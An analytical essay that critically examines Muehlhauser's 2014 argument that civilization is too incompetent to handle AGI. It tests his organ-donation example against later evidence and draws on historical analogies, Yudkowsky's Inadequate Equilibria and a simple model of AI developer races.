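# Luke Muehlhauser's "AGI outcomes and civilizational competence" (2014)

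## What did Muehlhauser say in 2014, and what did he leave unargued?

In October 2014 Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a short post, *AGI outcomes and civilizational competence*, on the institute's blog. He thought humanity probably could not handle artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a computer system that can do the jobs people do for pay. He gave little evidence, mainly a remark about climate change and two stories from meetings, and told readers he would not argue the case. He wanted somebody to work out how to study the question.

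MIRI is a research nonprofit that wants smarter-than-human AI to turn out well for people. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, MIRI dropped its old name, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, after 2012, and in 2013 it moved away from public outreach toward mathematical work on "Friendly AI", meaning AI that reliably acts in humanity's interest. Muehlhauser took charge in 2011. He recalled in *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director* (2015) that he had been reluctant to give up research for the job, and he left in June 2015 for a research post at the charity evaluator GiveWell. In the 2014 post, he counted fewer than five full-time Friendly AI researchers worldwide.

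MIRI had already explained its work partly by citing doubts about civilization. In October 2013, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, asked Muehlhauser and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky what they were working on and why. Yudkowsky began his answer with a doubt about how civilization was handling AI, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013).

### The terms

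Muehlhauser had settled on a meaning for AGI a year earlier, in MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013). He considered four possible tests, in what he took to be rising order of difficulty: fooling half the judges in a half-hour conversation, making coffee in a stranger's house, earning a university degree, and AI pioneer Nils Nilsson's "employment test". A machine passes Nilsson's test if it could completely take over economically important jobs. Muehlhauser suggested listing such jobs and setting a vocational exam for each, and he admitted that probably no single human would pass them all.

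Muehlhauser defined a *self-improving* AGI as one that raises its own capabilities, or those of successors it builds, through its own original research in computer science and robotics. Collecting more data or acquiring more computers does not count. He used "AGI" and "self-improving AGI" interchangeably because he expected self-improving systems to follow the first AGIs within decades at most. The *AGI control problem* is the partly technical, partly political problem of getting good outcomes from such a system.

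Muehlhauser never defined *civilizational competence*. Judging by his usage, it is how well a society's institutions and experts recognize a problem, agree on a remedy and carry it out. Sztompka used a similar phrase in a narrower sense in *Civilizational Incompetence* (1993), which is on the post's reading list. He blamed the slow recovery of post-communist Europe on inherited weaknesses in its entrepreneurial, civic and discourse culture.

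### From organ donors to AGI

The post opens with a remark by David Victor, a professor of international relations at the University of California, San Diego. He had said on the radio program *Radiolab* that stopping global warming at two degrees would take actions "so heroic that we're not going to see them on this planet". Muehlhauser later applied the line to AGI, adding "at least not anytime soon".

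Muehlhauser's first story is about a gathering of "movers and shakers" from science, technology, finance and politics, who were trading big ideas for improving the world. One of them proposed that countries copy each other's best practices, and gave organ donation as an example. Under an opt-out rule, the state treats adults as donors after death unless they have refused, whereas an opt-in rule requires people to sign up. Muehlhauser treated it as established that opt-out rules raise donation rates dramatically. Nobody at the gathering objected to the idea. People found it boring because it was so obviously good, agreed that it could never happen, and moved on to something more tractable.

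At a later meeting he told some economists that their recommendations were "straightforward econ 101" and that he had nothing to say against them. How, he asked, does one get policy-makers to adopt econ 101? The economists laughed and said that they had no idea. (Muehlhauser did not say what the recommendations were.)

He concluded directly from this that "This is not a civilization that should be playing with self-improving AGIs." A backhoe is a fine labor-saving machine, he wrote, but he would not put a two-year-old in the driver's seat. In a footnote, he quoted a darker comparison from *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which humans on the eve of runaway AI progress are "like small children playing with a bomb". Unlike the backhoe comparison, Bostrom's has no adult to turn to and many children, each with a separate trigger, so one child's good sense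 protects nobody.

Laid out in steps, with a note of what Muehlhauser offered for each, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Our civilization routinely fails at things that are easy and whose remedy everyone knows. *Supported, by the two anecdotes.*
2. Getting good outcomes from AGI is much harder than those things. *Supported in outline, by a sketch later in the post and a pointer to Bostrom's book.*
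3. A civilization that fails at the easy things will therefore probably fail at AGI. *Asserted.*
4. People will build AGI before very long anyway. *Supported on timing, by a survey of AI scientists. Asserted on motive: a self-improving AGI could give its makers the greatest first-mover advantage in history.*
5. Wise first builders would not be enough, because AGI gets easier to build with time and less wise teams will follow. *Asserted.*
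6. So society should work on AGI control earlier and harder than on problems that suit it better. *Follows if the rest holds.*

The argument depends mostly on the inference from failure at easy problems to failure at a hard one, and Muehlhauser himself gave a reason to doubt it. He called everything in the post "a gross simplification" because neither difficulty nor competence can be measured on a single scale, and different parts of a civilization are good at different things. The same countries that cannot change an organ donor rule build superb smartphones. Failure at organ donation is therefore evidence about AGI only to the extent that both would fail for the same reason, and he named no reason. In a footnote, he wrote that he had "purposely" not specified where civilization falls short, since he saw many causes, was unsure of each to a different degree, and found the details hard to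 express. That is candid, but it leaves a skeptical reader with very little to check.

Muehlhauser raised one counterexample. A person in 1950 might well have predicted all-out nuclear war within fifty years, but the war was avoided, "if only barely". He called it an interesting question whether competence jumps out of sheer necessity when capability jumps, and left it open. In the main text, he replied that he generally tries "to take the world at face value", which describes his temperament more than it answers the objection.

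The survey is the main quantitative evidence in the post. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Muehlhauser used an earlier report of the answers from one group, the 100 most-cited living AI scientists, 29 of whom had replied. Müller and Bostrom asked when a machine would exist that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The group's median answers were 2024 for a 10 percent chance, 2050 for 50 percent and 2070 for 90 percent. Across all 170 respondents, the median 50 percent date was 2040, so Muehlhauser had picked a relatively cautious group.

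Müller and Bostrom also asked how AGI would affect humanity in the long run, but Muehlhauser did not report the answers. On average, the most-cited scientists gave a 60 percent chance of a good or extremely good effect and a 21 percent chance of a bad or extremely bad one, including 8 percent for existential catastrophe. He therefore relied on their estimates of when AGI would arrive but not of how well it would go. He could have argued that people who build AI have no special knowledge of how governments behave, but he did not. A one-in-five chance of a bad outcome is hardly reassuring, though it is much less pessimistic than his own view.

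Those forecasts are now old. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with 2050 as the median year if so. That year matches the old survey's, but the new definition of AGI is much stricter. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Even these forecasts may put AGI too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous eighteen months of progress and found that AI experts had underestimated it, and that superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) had underestimated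 it even more. In November, Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported that some experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as the following year. These developments support the prediction that people would not hold off for long.

### A plan of study in two parts

Muehlhauser wrote, "I won't be arguing for my own view in this post," and instead asked how one might study the question. He proposed splitting it into how hard the AGI control problem is, and in which ways, and whether civilization will have the competence such a problem requires when AGI arrives. The timing matters because, as he noted, different kinds of competence are on different trends.

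Muehlhauser roughly sketched why he thought AGI would be hard to control. Some of the control problems have no precedent. Good outcomes from self-improving AGI seemed to him to require philosophical success that nobody has yet had, whereas engineers can write safe autopilot software without solving any philosophy. People also have no track record of controlling something more generally clever than themselves, and he compared the task to chimpanzees trying to make humans reliably do what the chimps want.

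Muehlhauser also said that we may get few chances. Humans usually get things right after dozens or hundreds of failures and seldom within the first five tries. With AGI there may be a point of no return, and we could reach it before anyone has practiced enough if nations or companies race in a way that rewards speed over safety, or if progress is rapid just when the new control problems start to matter. This argument depends on whether weaker systems fail first in ways people can see and survive, because civilization would then get its dozens of tries after all. Muehlhauser called a race likely but rapid progress only possible. He added that AGI looks especially prone to "positional externalities", harms that arise when one party's gain in relative standing pushes the others to match it, as in an arms race.

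History is the natural evidence for judging civilizational competence, and MIRI had already begun studying it. For MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013), the researcher Jonah Sinick looked for past events that resemble the invention of AGI. He and Muehlhauser listed six features a good analogy should share: the threat arrives at a somewhat unpredictable time, the world has little experience with it, a good outcome may need difficult global coordination, preparation may take a lot of careful work, policy-makers have strong personal reasons to solve the problem, and failure would be a global disaster.

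Climate change did badly as an analogy. Its harms fall mostly on poor people in poor countries, so leaders have much less at stake personally, and MIRI expected it to do far less damage than AGI. This is awkward for the post, which opens with David Victor. The opt-out rule would surely do worse, since any country can adopt it alone and the world has plenty of experience with it.

The 2008 financial crisis turned out to be the most informative case. It hurt a very broad range of people, including many in power, who still failed to foresee and prevent it. Working mainly from one book by Alan Blinder, a former Federal Reserve vice chairman, Sinick identified failings that could recur with AI. Senior officials were overconfident and ignored a warning about excessive borrowing, and some risks went unaddressed because no agency was responsible for them. He called the crisis "a small but significant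 challenge" to the idea that policy-makers will deal with AI successfully. MIRI drew no confident conclusion from so few cases, and Sinick studied ozone-destroying chemicals and the Cuban missile crisis too briefly to provide much evidence. Even so, these case studies are closer to what the plan calls for than any of the post's anecdotes.

The post's reading list includes more work of this kind. Gary Libecap investigated why the world deals effectively with some global externalities and not others, and Cass Sunstein examined why the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer won wider support than the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. Scott Sagan summarized a long dispute between two theories of system accidents, "high reliability theory" and "normal accidents theory", which scholars test against historical data. The list also includes collections of technological disasters, a paper by Yudkowsky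 on biases that may skew judgments of catastrophic risk, and several studies of when experts judge well. Muehlhauser included the studies of experts because a civilization is presumably more competent where its experts can tell what an intervention is likely to do.

### Why he rested on many models

Muehlhauser wrote that his pessimism did not follow from any conceptual argument or simple extrapolation of trends. He compared it to judging whether self-driving taxis or a Mars colony is more likely within thirty years. To judge that, we would consider the pace of each technology, spending, incentives, the coordination required and expert opinion, and then adjust for particular facts such as radiation hazards in space.

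Muehlhauser's *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013) describes the method. An *inside view* predicts from a detailed picture of how a thing works. An *outside view* ignores the details and predicts from how similar things have gone. Both do poorly when nobody understands a thing's workings well and nothing else resembles it closely, and people who rely on outside views end up in "reference class tennis", each insisting on a different set of similar cases. His remedy was to use many outside views, weight each by its relevance, and then adjust the result with whatever inside knowledge one has. For example, to choose a restaurant in a strange city, you could combine the online reviews, a friend's opinion and your own liking for Asian food, then adjust for having just eaten a fruit that makes sour things taste sweet.

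The post also mentions a similar approach that Karnofsky called "cluster thinking", which means weighing several perspectives and limiting how much any shaky one can count. In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Karnofsky contrasted it with reasoning of the form "A, and B, and C, therefore X", where one wrong step can ruin the result. His example was the economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival. Hanson's case has ten propositions, each with a probability between 50 and 80 percent. Multiplying ten such numbers gives between 0.1 and 11 percent, but if just one of them should have been one in 100,000, the answer is too high by a factor of tens of thousands.

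This makes it understandable that Muehlhauser offered no proof, but his view is no easier to assess. Karnofsky conceded that cluster thinking is hard to describe and that chains of explicit premises are better for discussion, because they show where people disagree. He recommended cluster thinking for making good decisions and said it often leaves one's beliefs unsettled, whereas Muehlhauser used it to support a belief. Karnofsky also associated it with "regression to normality", the principle that an argument needs stronger support the stranger its practical implications are. Muehlhauser's conclusion that humanity would probably mishandle machines nobody knew how to build was very strange in 2014, so a strict cluster thinker might have given it rather little weight.

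Muehlhauser seems to have recognized part of the difficulty. He wrote that explaining where such a view comes from takes a lot of work, which might be why he had seen no good, thorough case for either optimism or pessimism. Settling the matter, if it can be settled, would take at least a book.

### What follows if he is right, and if he is wrong

Muehlhauser wrote that a civilization that cannot manage to switch to opt-out organ donation will have to "start earlier, try harder, spend more" on surviving AGI than on things it is naturally good at. He compared it to a 5'3" person who wants to play in the NBA and has to put more time into basketball than into goals that suit a short person better. He did not say how much more effort surviving AGI would take.

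The analogy is hard to reconcile with the line he borrowed from Victor. If the necessary actions are so heroic that nobody will take them, the short player's extra training is wasted and he should pick another sport. The advice makes sense only if early work can make the later task less heroic. That August, MIRI (2014) had offered a precedent from computer security, where researchers successfully studied covert channels (hidden routes by which a system can leak information) decades before anyone saw one in the wild. MIRI did not claim to know that early work on AGI would succeed in the same way.

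If Muehlhauser's pessimism was wrong, civilization was on course to handle AGI as it had handled CFCs, the chemicals that deplete the ozone layer, and there might be more urgent things to do than advance Friendly AI theory. Even then, he wrote, it would be surprising if more of this work was not worthwhile, given how few people were doing it. His pessimism therefore mattered little to the case for hiring one more researcher, but it did matter to the much larger claim that a whole society should shift its priorities.

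## Do his examples show that humanity is not competent enough?

We can check the organ donation example, unlike the economists' advice, which the post doesn't specify. The post returns to organ donation several times, and since 2014 more governments have tried the remedy and researchers have measured the results.

### Governments did adopt the opt-out rule

Opt-out organ donation was already standard practice in much of the world when the people at Muehlhauser's gathering agreed that it could never become so. Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, counted 39 countries that had adopted the rule by the end of 2019, 24 of them before 1995.

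More countries then switched to opt-out donation. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Opt out legislation reports*, Wales switched in December 2015, England in May 2020, Scotland in March 2021 and Northern Ireland in June 2023. The Netherlands switched in July 2020. The British votes were lopsided. The Organ Donation Joint Working Group, presenting *A Bolder, Braver Approach for Organ Donation in the UK* (2026), gave the final count as 43 to 8 in Wales and 116 to 3 in Scotland, and noted that nobody formally objected to the English bill.

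The English law came slowly, though, after 15 years of parliamentary debate that Mc Laughlin, Williams and colleagues (2024) reviewed in *Evaluation of the Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019 in England*. The example holds up better in Muehlhauser's own country. Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2019), in *Does changing defaults save lives?*, reported that a handful of American states had considered opt-out laws and none had enacted one. Brazil enacted one in 1997 but repealed it a year later, after many people came to fear that doctors would put harvesting organs ahead of saving lives. Adoption is patchy, but it was plainly wrong to call it "impossible".

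### The remedy did little by itself

The policy looked obvious largely because of one comparison, made by two behavioral scientists in 2003, of 11 European countries. As Dallacker and colleagues summarize it, an average of 98 percent of people counted as consenting in the seven opt-out countries, against about 15 percent in the four opt-in countries. But under an opt-out rule, "consenting" means only that a person never filed an objection, so these percentages don't measure how many transplants took place. Some well-known people missed the difference. Collins, in *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?*, quotes the behavioral economist Dan Ariely describing the chart as if it showed levels of donation. The 2003 researchers had estimated actual donations separately and found a much smaller increase of 16 percent.

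For a long time, most of the evidence suggested that opt-out rules increase donation. In 14 studies comparing countries, gathered by Steffel and colleagues, donation rates were on average roughly 30 percent higher under opt-out rules. Most before-and-after studies of single countries also found increases, some of them very large. Kidney donations rose by 86 percent in Belgium after its 1986 law and by 565 percent in Singapore after its 1987 law. Most of this work had been published by 2014, so Muehlhauser's belief was reasonable.

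But countries with opt-out rules also differ from others in hospital capacity, religion and much else, and statistical controls account for only some of these differences. The before-and-after studies mostly didn't account for other changes at the time. Chile was a counterexample, since donation there fell by 29 percent over the two years after the switch to opt-out, and more families refused. Steffel and colleagues favored opt-out rules but treated the default as one factor among many, and wanted governments to pair it with support for families and investment in hospitals.

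Dallacker and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by following each country over time and allowing for its existing trend. Only five of their 39 countries had both usable data and a real change of practice: Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales. The records start between 1988 and 2000 and run to 2022. The odds of donation rose by about 2.7 percent a year regardless of the rule. The switch itself was associated with a 1.7 percent fall in the odds, with an uncertainty range from a 6.6 percent fall to a 3.5 percent rise. In case the rule needed time to work, they also checked whether donations began to climb faster after the switch, and found no sign that they did. Five countries is a small sample, and the switch may have worked in one of them even if the average shows no benefit. Still, the results make a dramatic overall effect unlikely.

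Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, added a comparison group. They took six places that switched between 2000 and 2023 (Slovakia, Argentina, Wales, England, the Netherlands and Scotland) and 18 countries that kept opt-in rules throughout, and asked how donor numbers diverged after each switch. This is their result, in donors per million people per year:

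| | Average change after switching | 95% confidence interval | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceased donors | +1.21 (+7%) | −0.70 to +3.12 | No |
| Living donors | −4.59 (−29%) | −8.63 to −0.55 | Yes |
| All donors | −3.38 | −8.37 to +1.62 | No |

The fall in living donors, most of whom give a kidney, was a surprise. Güntürkün and colleagues think that people who hear about an opt-out law assume it has solved the shortage. In surveys and experiments, people under an opt-out rule were less willing to give an organ to a friend or stranger and more convinced that supply was already sufficient. Willingness to give to close family changed less. That makes the size of the fall hard to explain, since by the researchers' figures altruistic gifts made up only about a tenth of living kidney donations in the United Kingdom. Three of the six switches also came during the pandemic,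 which may have disrupted surgery more in some countries than in others. The mechanism is plausible, but the 29 percent figure warrants some caution.

### What happened in England

England is the best-documented case, because officials wrote down in advance what they expected. NHS Blood and Transplant runs organ donation in the UK, and its statisticians measure consent as the share of families who agree when approached about donating a relative's organs. The rate had been rising for years. In the agency's *Evaluation of the impact of opt out legislation on consent rates*, from July 2023, the statisticians report having projected a rate of 73 percent without the new opt-out law and 78 percent with it. After allowing two years for the law to settle in, they found that families agreed in 61 percent of the next 1,161 conversations.

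England's consent rate kept falling, from 68.6 percent in 2020/21 to 58.6 percent in 2024/25, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Opt Out Legislation Summary Report* (2025). NHS Blood and Transplant (2026) reported in August that the rate for the whole UK was 57 percent in 2025/26. That year the law presumed consent in 1,092 cases, and the family refused in 602 of them. In the same year, 434 people died waiting for a transplant. The number of deceased donors has barely changed, from 1,397 in 2021/22 to 1,429 in 2025/26, while the active waiting list grew from 6,260 to 8,280, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Donation and Transplantation Activity Data* (2026).

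The law probably did not cause the decline. It took effect during the first Covid lockdown, and the statisticians conceded that it may never be possible to separate the two effects. Mc Laughlin and colleagues, who evaluated the law independently, thought the pandemic was the more likely cause. But they found no sign that the law had achieved its purpose of raising consent.

The main reason seems to be that families still decide. England chose a "soft" opt-out, so relatives can in practice overrule both presumed consent and the dead person's registered wish. Mays explains in *England's organ donation law* that lawmakers wanted to avoid the appearance of state overreach. Mc Laughlin and colleagues interviewed 103 relatives and friends about 83 potential donors, and most families felt the decision was theirs regardless of the law. They also did not regard the dead person's silence as a real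 choice.

A defender of Muehlhauser could reply that a competent country would have gone further and taken the decision away from families, as Austria nearly does. But whether the state should overrule a grieving family is a dispute about values, so a government that leaves the decision to families has not failed at something easy.

### Will or knowledge?

Muehlhauser described the story as a failure of will, in which everybody knows the answer and nobody acts on it. Britain looks more like the reverse, because its politicians acted nearly unanimously on an answer that was mostly wrong.

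Mc Laughlin and colleagues found that members of Parliament at first argued about whether an opt-out law would work, but over time came to see it as the right thing to do regardless of the mixed evidence. The thought that it would at least not make matters worse helped win over doubters. Many pointed to Spain, which has an opt-out law and almost twice the UK's donation rate. British politicians copied that law, the only part of the Spanish system they could adopt by a vote. But Spanish families are as involved in the decision as English ones, and Spain also has more intensive care beds, simpler forms, more routes to donation, and hospital staff who regard donation as a normal part of end-of-life care.

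The post contains the same mistake they made. This badly weakens the example, since a country that ignored the advice in 2014 would have lost very little. But the mistake also suggests another, arguably better, reason for pessimism, because a room full of capable people agreed that a weak remedy was too obvious to discuss.

But these institutions also showed a kind of competence the post hardly considers, the ability to find out that they were wrong. The statisticians chose their test before the law took effect and reported an unwelcome result three years later. By January 2026 the official advice had changed. In NHS Blood and Transplant's *International experts advise on action to support more families to say yes* (2026), the joint working group said that legislation alone is not enough to raise consent, though it still credited the laws with some good effects.

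### Climate, the ozone layer and the bomb

Victor's forecast that the world would not hold warming to two degrees has held up much better. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) projected 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if governments keep their pledges, as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) gives a similar figure of 2.7°C under current policies and concludes that overall progress had stalled for five years. Warming stays below two degrees, at 1.9°C, only in its most optimistic case, in which every government meets every target it has announced.

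Civilization is missing the target Victor named, but it is doing a good deal to limit emissions. Even if countries fully delivered their pledges, greenhouse gas emissions in 2035 would be 6 billion tonnes above a path that keeps warming below two degrees, according to UNEP's summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). That gap is about a tenth of what the world emitted in 2025. Solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and UNEP sees evidence that climate policies cut emissions. Average emissions growth fell from 1.7 percent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 percent a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

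Muehlhauser himself cites the handling of CFCs as a success. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to phase out the main ozone-destroying chemicals, and they did so. Jonah Sinick, who investigated the episode for MIRI in 2013, thought policy-makers might have solved a global risk surprisingly quickly, though people dispute whether they acted promptly enough. The problem was also fairly easy to solve, because a small industry made the chemicals, substitutes were within reach, and the extra ultraviolet light would have caused skin cancer in rich countries as well as poor ones.

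The avoidance of nuclear war is harder to interpret, because fifty years without one could mean that leaders were competent or that they were lucky. If the risk had been 1 percent every year, which is far too high for a catastrophe of that size, the chance of getting through fifty years would still have been 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 percent. We can therefore infer from survival that the yearly risk was probably not very high, but not that it was acceptably low. Sinick made a related point about the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Even if it had only a 1 percent chance of ending in all-out war, he wrote, the way leaders handled it counts against the hope that elites will handle AI well, because those leaders had every personal reason to avoid the war, though he called this only a guess.

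### Which of these cases resemble AGI?

Sinick and Muehlhauser's six criteria for a good historical analogy help weigh these cases against each other. MIRI applied all six only to smallpox and the 2008 financial crisis. The table below applies them more roughly to the other cases.

| Case | Uncertain timing | Little experience | Hard global coordination | Long preparation | Leaders' own stake | Global disaster |
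|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out donation | No | No | No | No | Weak | No |
| Climate change | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak | Partly |
| CFCs | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Moderate | Yes |
| Smallpox eradication | No | Partly | Yes | Mostly done beforehand | Moderate | Yes |
| 2008 crisis | Yes | Partly | National only | Unclear | Moderate | Partly |
| Nuclear war | Yes | Yes | Mainly two powers | Partly | Strong | Yes |

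Organ donation, the example the post relies on most, has almost nothing in common with the problem of handling AGI. Climate change has more in common with it, but that example has the weaknesses MIRI had already pointed out.

Eradicating smallpox was a triumph of coordination. The disease was still killing about 2 million people a year in 1966, and by 1979 it was gone. But before the global campaign began, the world had lived with smallpox for millennia, several countries had eliminated it, and most of the preparation was complete. These advantages made eradication easier, and few people would worry about AGI if it came with similar ones.

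The remaining examples are the financial crisis and nuclear weapons. The financial crisis was unusual only in its scale, and policy-makers failed to prevent it even though that would have taken national coordination, which is easier than global coordination. Many people in finance had no reason to prevent it, and some of the key figures collected large bonuses. In the nuclear case, leaders had the strongest possible motive to avoid war and did avoid it, despite a number of poor decisions. Neither case justifies Muehlhauser's level of pessimism, and two cases are too few to generalize from. They do support some worry, and he would have done better to build the post on them.

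### From easy failures to hard ones

Suppose organ donation had been what Muehlhauser took it for, an easy and effective reform that governments ignored. Would that tell us much about AGI? It depends on how much likelier the easy failure is in a civilization that would also fail at the hard task:

odds of failing at AGI, after seeing the easy failure = odds before × (chance of the easy failure if we would fail at AGI ÷ chance of the easy failure if we would succeed)

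Suppose, for illustration, that failure and success with AGI start out equally likely. If governments neglect small reforms 90 percent of the time in worlds where they would mishandle AGI, and 80 percent of the time in worlds where they would handle it well, then seeing the neglect raises the probability of failure from 50 percent to only 53 percent. If the second figure were 30 percent, the probability would rise to 75 percent. Muehlhauser's inference depends on something like the second case.

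Governments may handle a grave threat better than they handle minor reforms, most obviously because their attention is limited. They can deal with only so many things at once, so minor reforms wait even in well-run countries. People at the gathering likewise found organ donation boring and went on to the next idea. Presidents would not be bored by a threat to their own lives and their children's.

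Self-interest is less reliable than it looks, because it motivates caution only in leaders who believe in the danger. Sinick expected that people who thought the risk from AI was small would assume that somebody else would deal with it or that it would never affect them. Self-interest can also work against caution. An opt-out law passed 116 to 3 partly because almost nobody stood to lose from it. AGI offers its makers money and power, so high stakes will bring opponents of caution as well as attention. Even with everyone watching, a hard problem may therefore go worse than an easy one that was ignored, for reasons that the easy one doesn't involve.

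Taking failure at small things as proof of failure at everything comes close to the careless cynicism that Yudkowsky later warned against. If a single cause could produce failure in both organ donation and AGI, mistaken agreement about what works is a better candidate than boredom. Such a mistake was survivable in organ donation because the same situation recurs thousands of times a year and statisticians could count the results. If Muehlhauser was right that AGI may allow only a few tries, governments could promptly adopt, by a large majority, the remedy that every expert recommends and find out too late that it does very little.

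## Why would a society of capable people fail at easy things?

Muehlhauser's inference from easy failures to hard ones depends on the failures sharing a cause, but he didn't name one. Yudkowsky (2017) proposed one in *Inadequate Equilibria*. He argued that capable, well-meaning people often produce bad results together because each responds sensibly to incentives that the others create.

Muehlhauser's main example is intravenous food for babies who cannot digest normally. American hospitals used a formula whose only fat came from soybean oil, and many babies suffered liver damage. In one small trial on babies with damaged livers, 18 of the 49 who stayed on soybean oil died or needed a transplant, compared with 4 of the 42 who received fish oil. Yet in 2012 only one American hospital could supply the fish-oil version, and selling it across state lines was illegal.

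### Efficient, inexploitable, adequate

Yudkowsky built his account on share prices. A market is *efficient*, relative to you, if you can't predict which way its prices will move on average. Microsoft's share price may look badly wrong in hindsight, but anyone who could see the error today would trade on it, which would correct the price.

House prices lack this correction. An investor who thinks a share is too expensive can short it, which means borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later for less. Nobody can short a particular house. Yudkowsky imagined a town with 10,000 houses for sale, 20,000 buyers who think prices can only rise, and 10,000 investors who expect a fall. The optimists outbid each other until half of them give up, and the investors can only stay away. He called such a market *inexploitable*, because investors who see that its prices are wrong cannot profit from it.

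*Adequacy* extends the idea beyond money. Part of a society is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if somebody has already taken every obvious opportunity to save lives that cheaply. It is inadequate at that price if a well-known method goes unused. A health system might be adequate at $10 a life and inadequate at $1,000. Muehlhauser's "civilizational competence" has no such units, which is one reason it is hard to test.

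### Why one altruist is not enough

Yudkowsky used a toy model of academic research to show how a system can stay inadequate. In the model, every project needs a researcher and a funder. Researchers want citations, and one of them will always take a visible project that promises at least two citations per working day, such as 80 citations for 40 days of work.

Suppose the funders care only about health and will pay up to $100 for a year of healthy life. A project that would buy a thousand years per dollar may still go undone if it would earn researchers too few citations. But a single researcher who is willing to give up citations can fix this by taking the project, which the funders will gladly pay for. A second altruistic researcher can then take the next-best neglected project, at perhaps 500 years per dollar.

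Now suppose that the funders want prestige instead. Yudkowsky measured this in Hawkings. If some funder will always pay $50,000 for an association with Stephen Hawking, the going rate is 20 millionths of a Hawking, or 20 microHawkings, per dollar. Researchers and funders will then carry out projects that offer both two citations a day and 20 microHawkings per dollar. They will ignore a project that would buy 100 years of healthy life per dollar but offers few citations and little prestige. An altruistic researcher cannot find a funder for it, and an altruistic funder cannot find a qualified researcher, so the project happens only if the two find each other.

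Yudkowsky admitted a gap in the argument, since academia matches researchers with funders much less efficiently than a stock market matches buyers with sellers. He also introduced the prestige motive as an assumption, but soon described real academia as if he had established that motive. The model shows how decent people could leave cheap, valuable work undone, but it gives no evidence of how often this happens.

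MIRI was partly an attempt to avoid this problem. Yudkowsky explained that it relied on individual donations so that its researchers would not have to compete to publish in journals. That may have freed them to work on Friendly AI, but the field was still tiny in 2014.

### Three causes of failure

Yudkowsky sorted the causes of such failures, "somewhat arbitrarily", into three groups. One is that decision-makers may gain nothing by deciding well. In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the book's first chapter, he accused the Bank of Japan of costing the country trillions of dollars by creating too little money. Its governors earned no bonus when the economy grew, and nobody else could set the money supply. The bank changed its policy under a new governor in 2013, and Yudkowsky reported that the economy, which had been shrinking, then grew by 2.3 percent. This is some evidence for his view, but the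 recovery could have had other causes.

Another cause is that people who know something may have no credible way to pass it on. In the standard example, a sound used car is worth $10,000, but a buyer who fears a hidden fault may offer only $8,000. Honest sellers then withdraw, which gives buyers more reason to be suspicious. Yudkowsky thought warnings work similarly. So many people demand attention for so many outrages that listeners cannot tell a true warning, such as one about baby formula, from the rest. Warnings about AGI had this problem badly in 2014, when one of their main sources was a nonprofit whose income depended on donors believing them.

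The cause he stressed most is the bad *Nash equilibrium*, a state that nobody can improve on by acting alone. Buyers and sellers use the classified-ads site Craigslist because each group finds the other there. If a better site opens, the first person to switch finds it empty. If everyone moved at once, they would be happier and have no reason to go back.

### From hockey helmets to AGI

Muehlhauser had used a similar example to explain positional externalities in a footnote to MIRI's 2014 post. He quoted the economist Robert Frank on fellow economist Thomas Schelling's observation that hockey players left to themselves almost never wore helmets, although almost all of them would have voted for a helmet rule in a secret ballot. Playing without a helmet may make it slightly easier to see and hear, but once everyone does it, no one has an advantage and all the players are in more danger.

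The helmet problem is harder than the Craigslist problem because even if every hockey player wore a helmet, each would still be tempted to take it off, so hockey needs a rule and a referee. Yudkowsky similarly found it unsurprising that people fail to cooperate without enforcement when each gains by cheating, and was more frustrated by cases where a better state would be stable if people could reach it.

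A race between AI developers could be either kind of problem, depending on what the developers believe. The numbers below are invented and show how much one developer values each outcome.

| The developer's choice | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 3 | 0 |
| Rush, believing the danger is small | 4 | 1 |
| Rush, believing a rushed AGI would probably ruin its maker | 2 | 1 |

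A developer who thinks the danger is small faces the helmet problem and will rush whatever the rival does, because rushing is worth 4 rather than 3 if the rival is careful, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival rushes. A developer who fears ruin prefers to be careful if the rival is too, because care is then worth 3 and rushing only 2. Two such developers could both stay careful without a referee if they trusted each other. If the rival is careful with probability *p*, care is worth 3*p* on average to each of them and rushing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so care is the better choice only when *p* is more than one half.

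Persuading developers of the danger and letting them check on each other would make a race easier to stop. Having more developers makes it harder. If five rivals each independently have an 80 percent chance of being careful, the chance that all five are careful is only 33 percent. Muehlhauser also worries that AGI may offer the greatest first-mover advantage in history, and a bigger prize gives developers more reason to rush.

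### Yudkowsky on AI

Yudkowsky expected civilization to mishandle AI before he had this theory. In the 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy published, he said he was neutral about the causes of "civilizational incompetence" and trusted the observation more than any explanation of it. He had observed that almost nobody was working seriously on Friendly AI.

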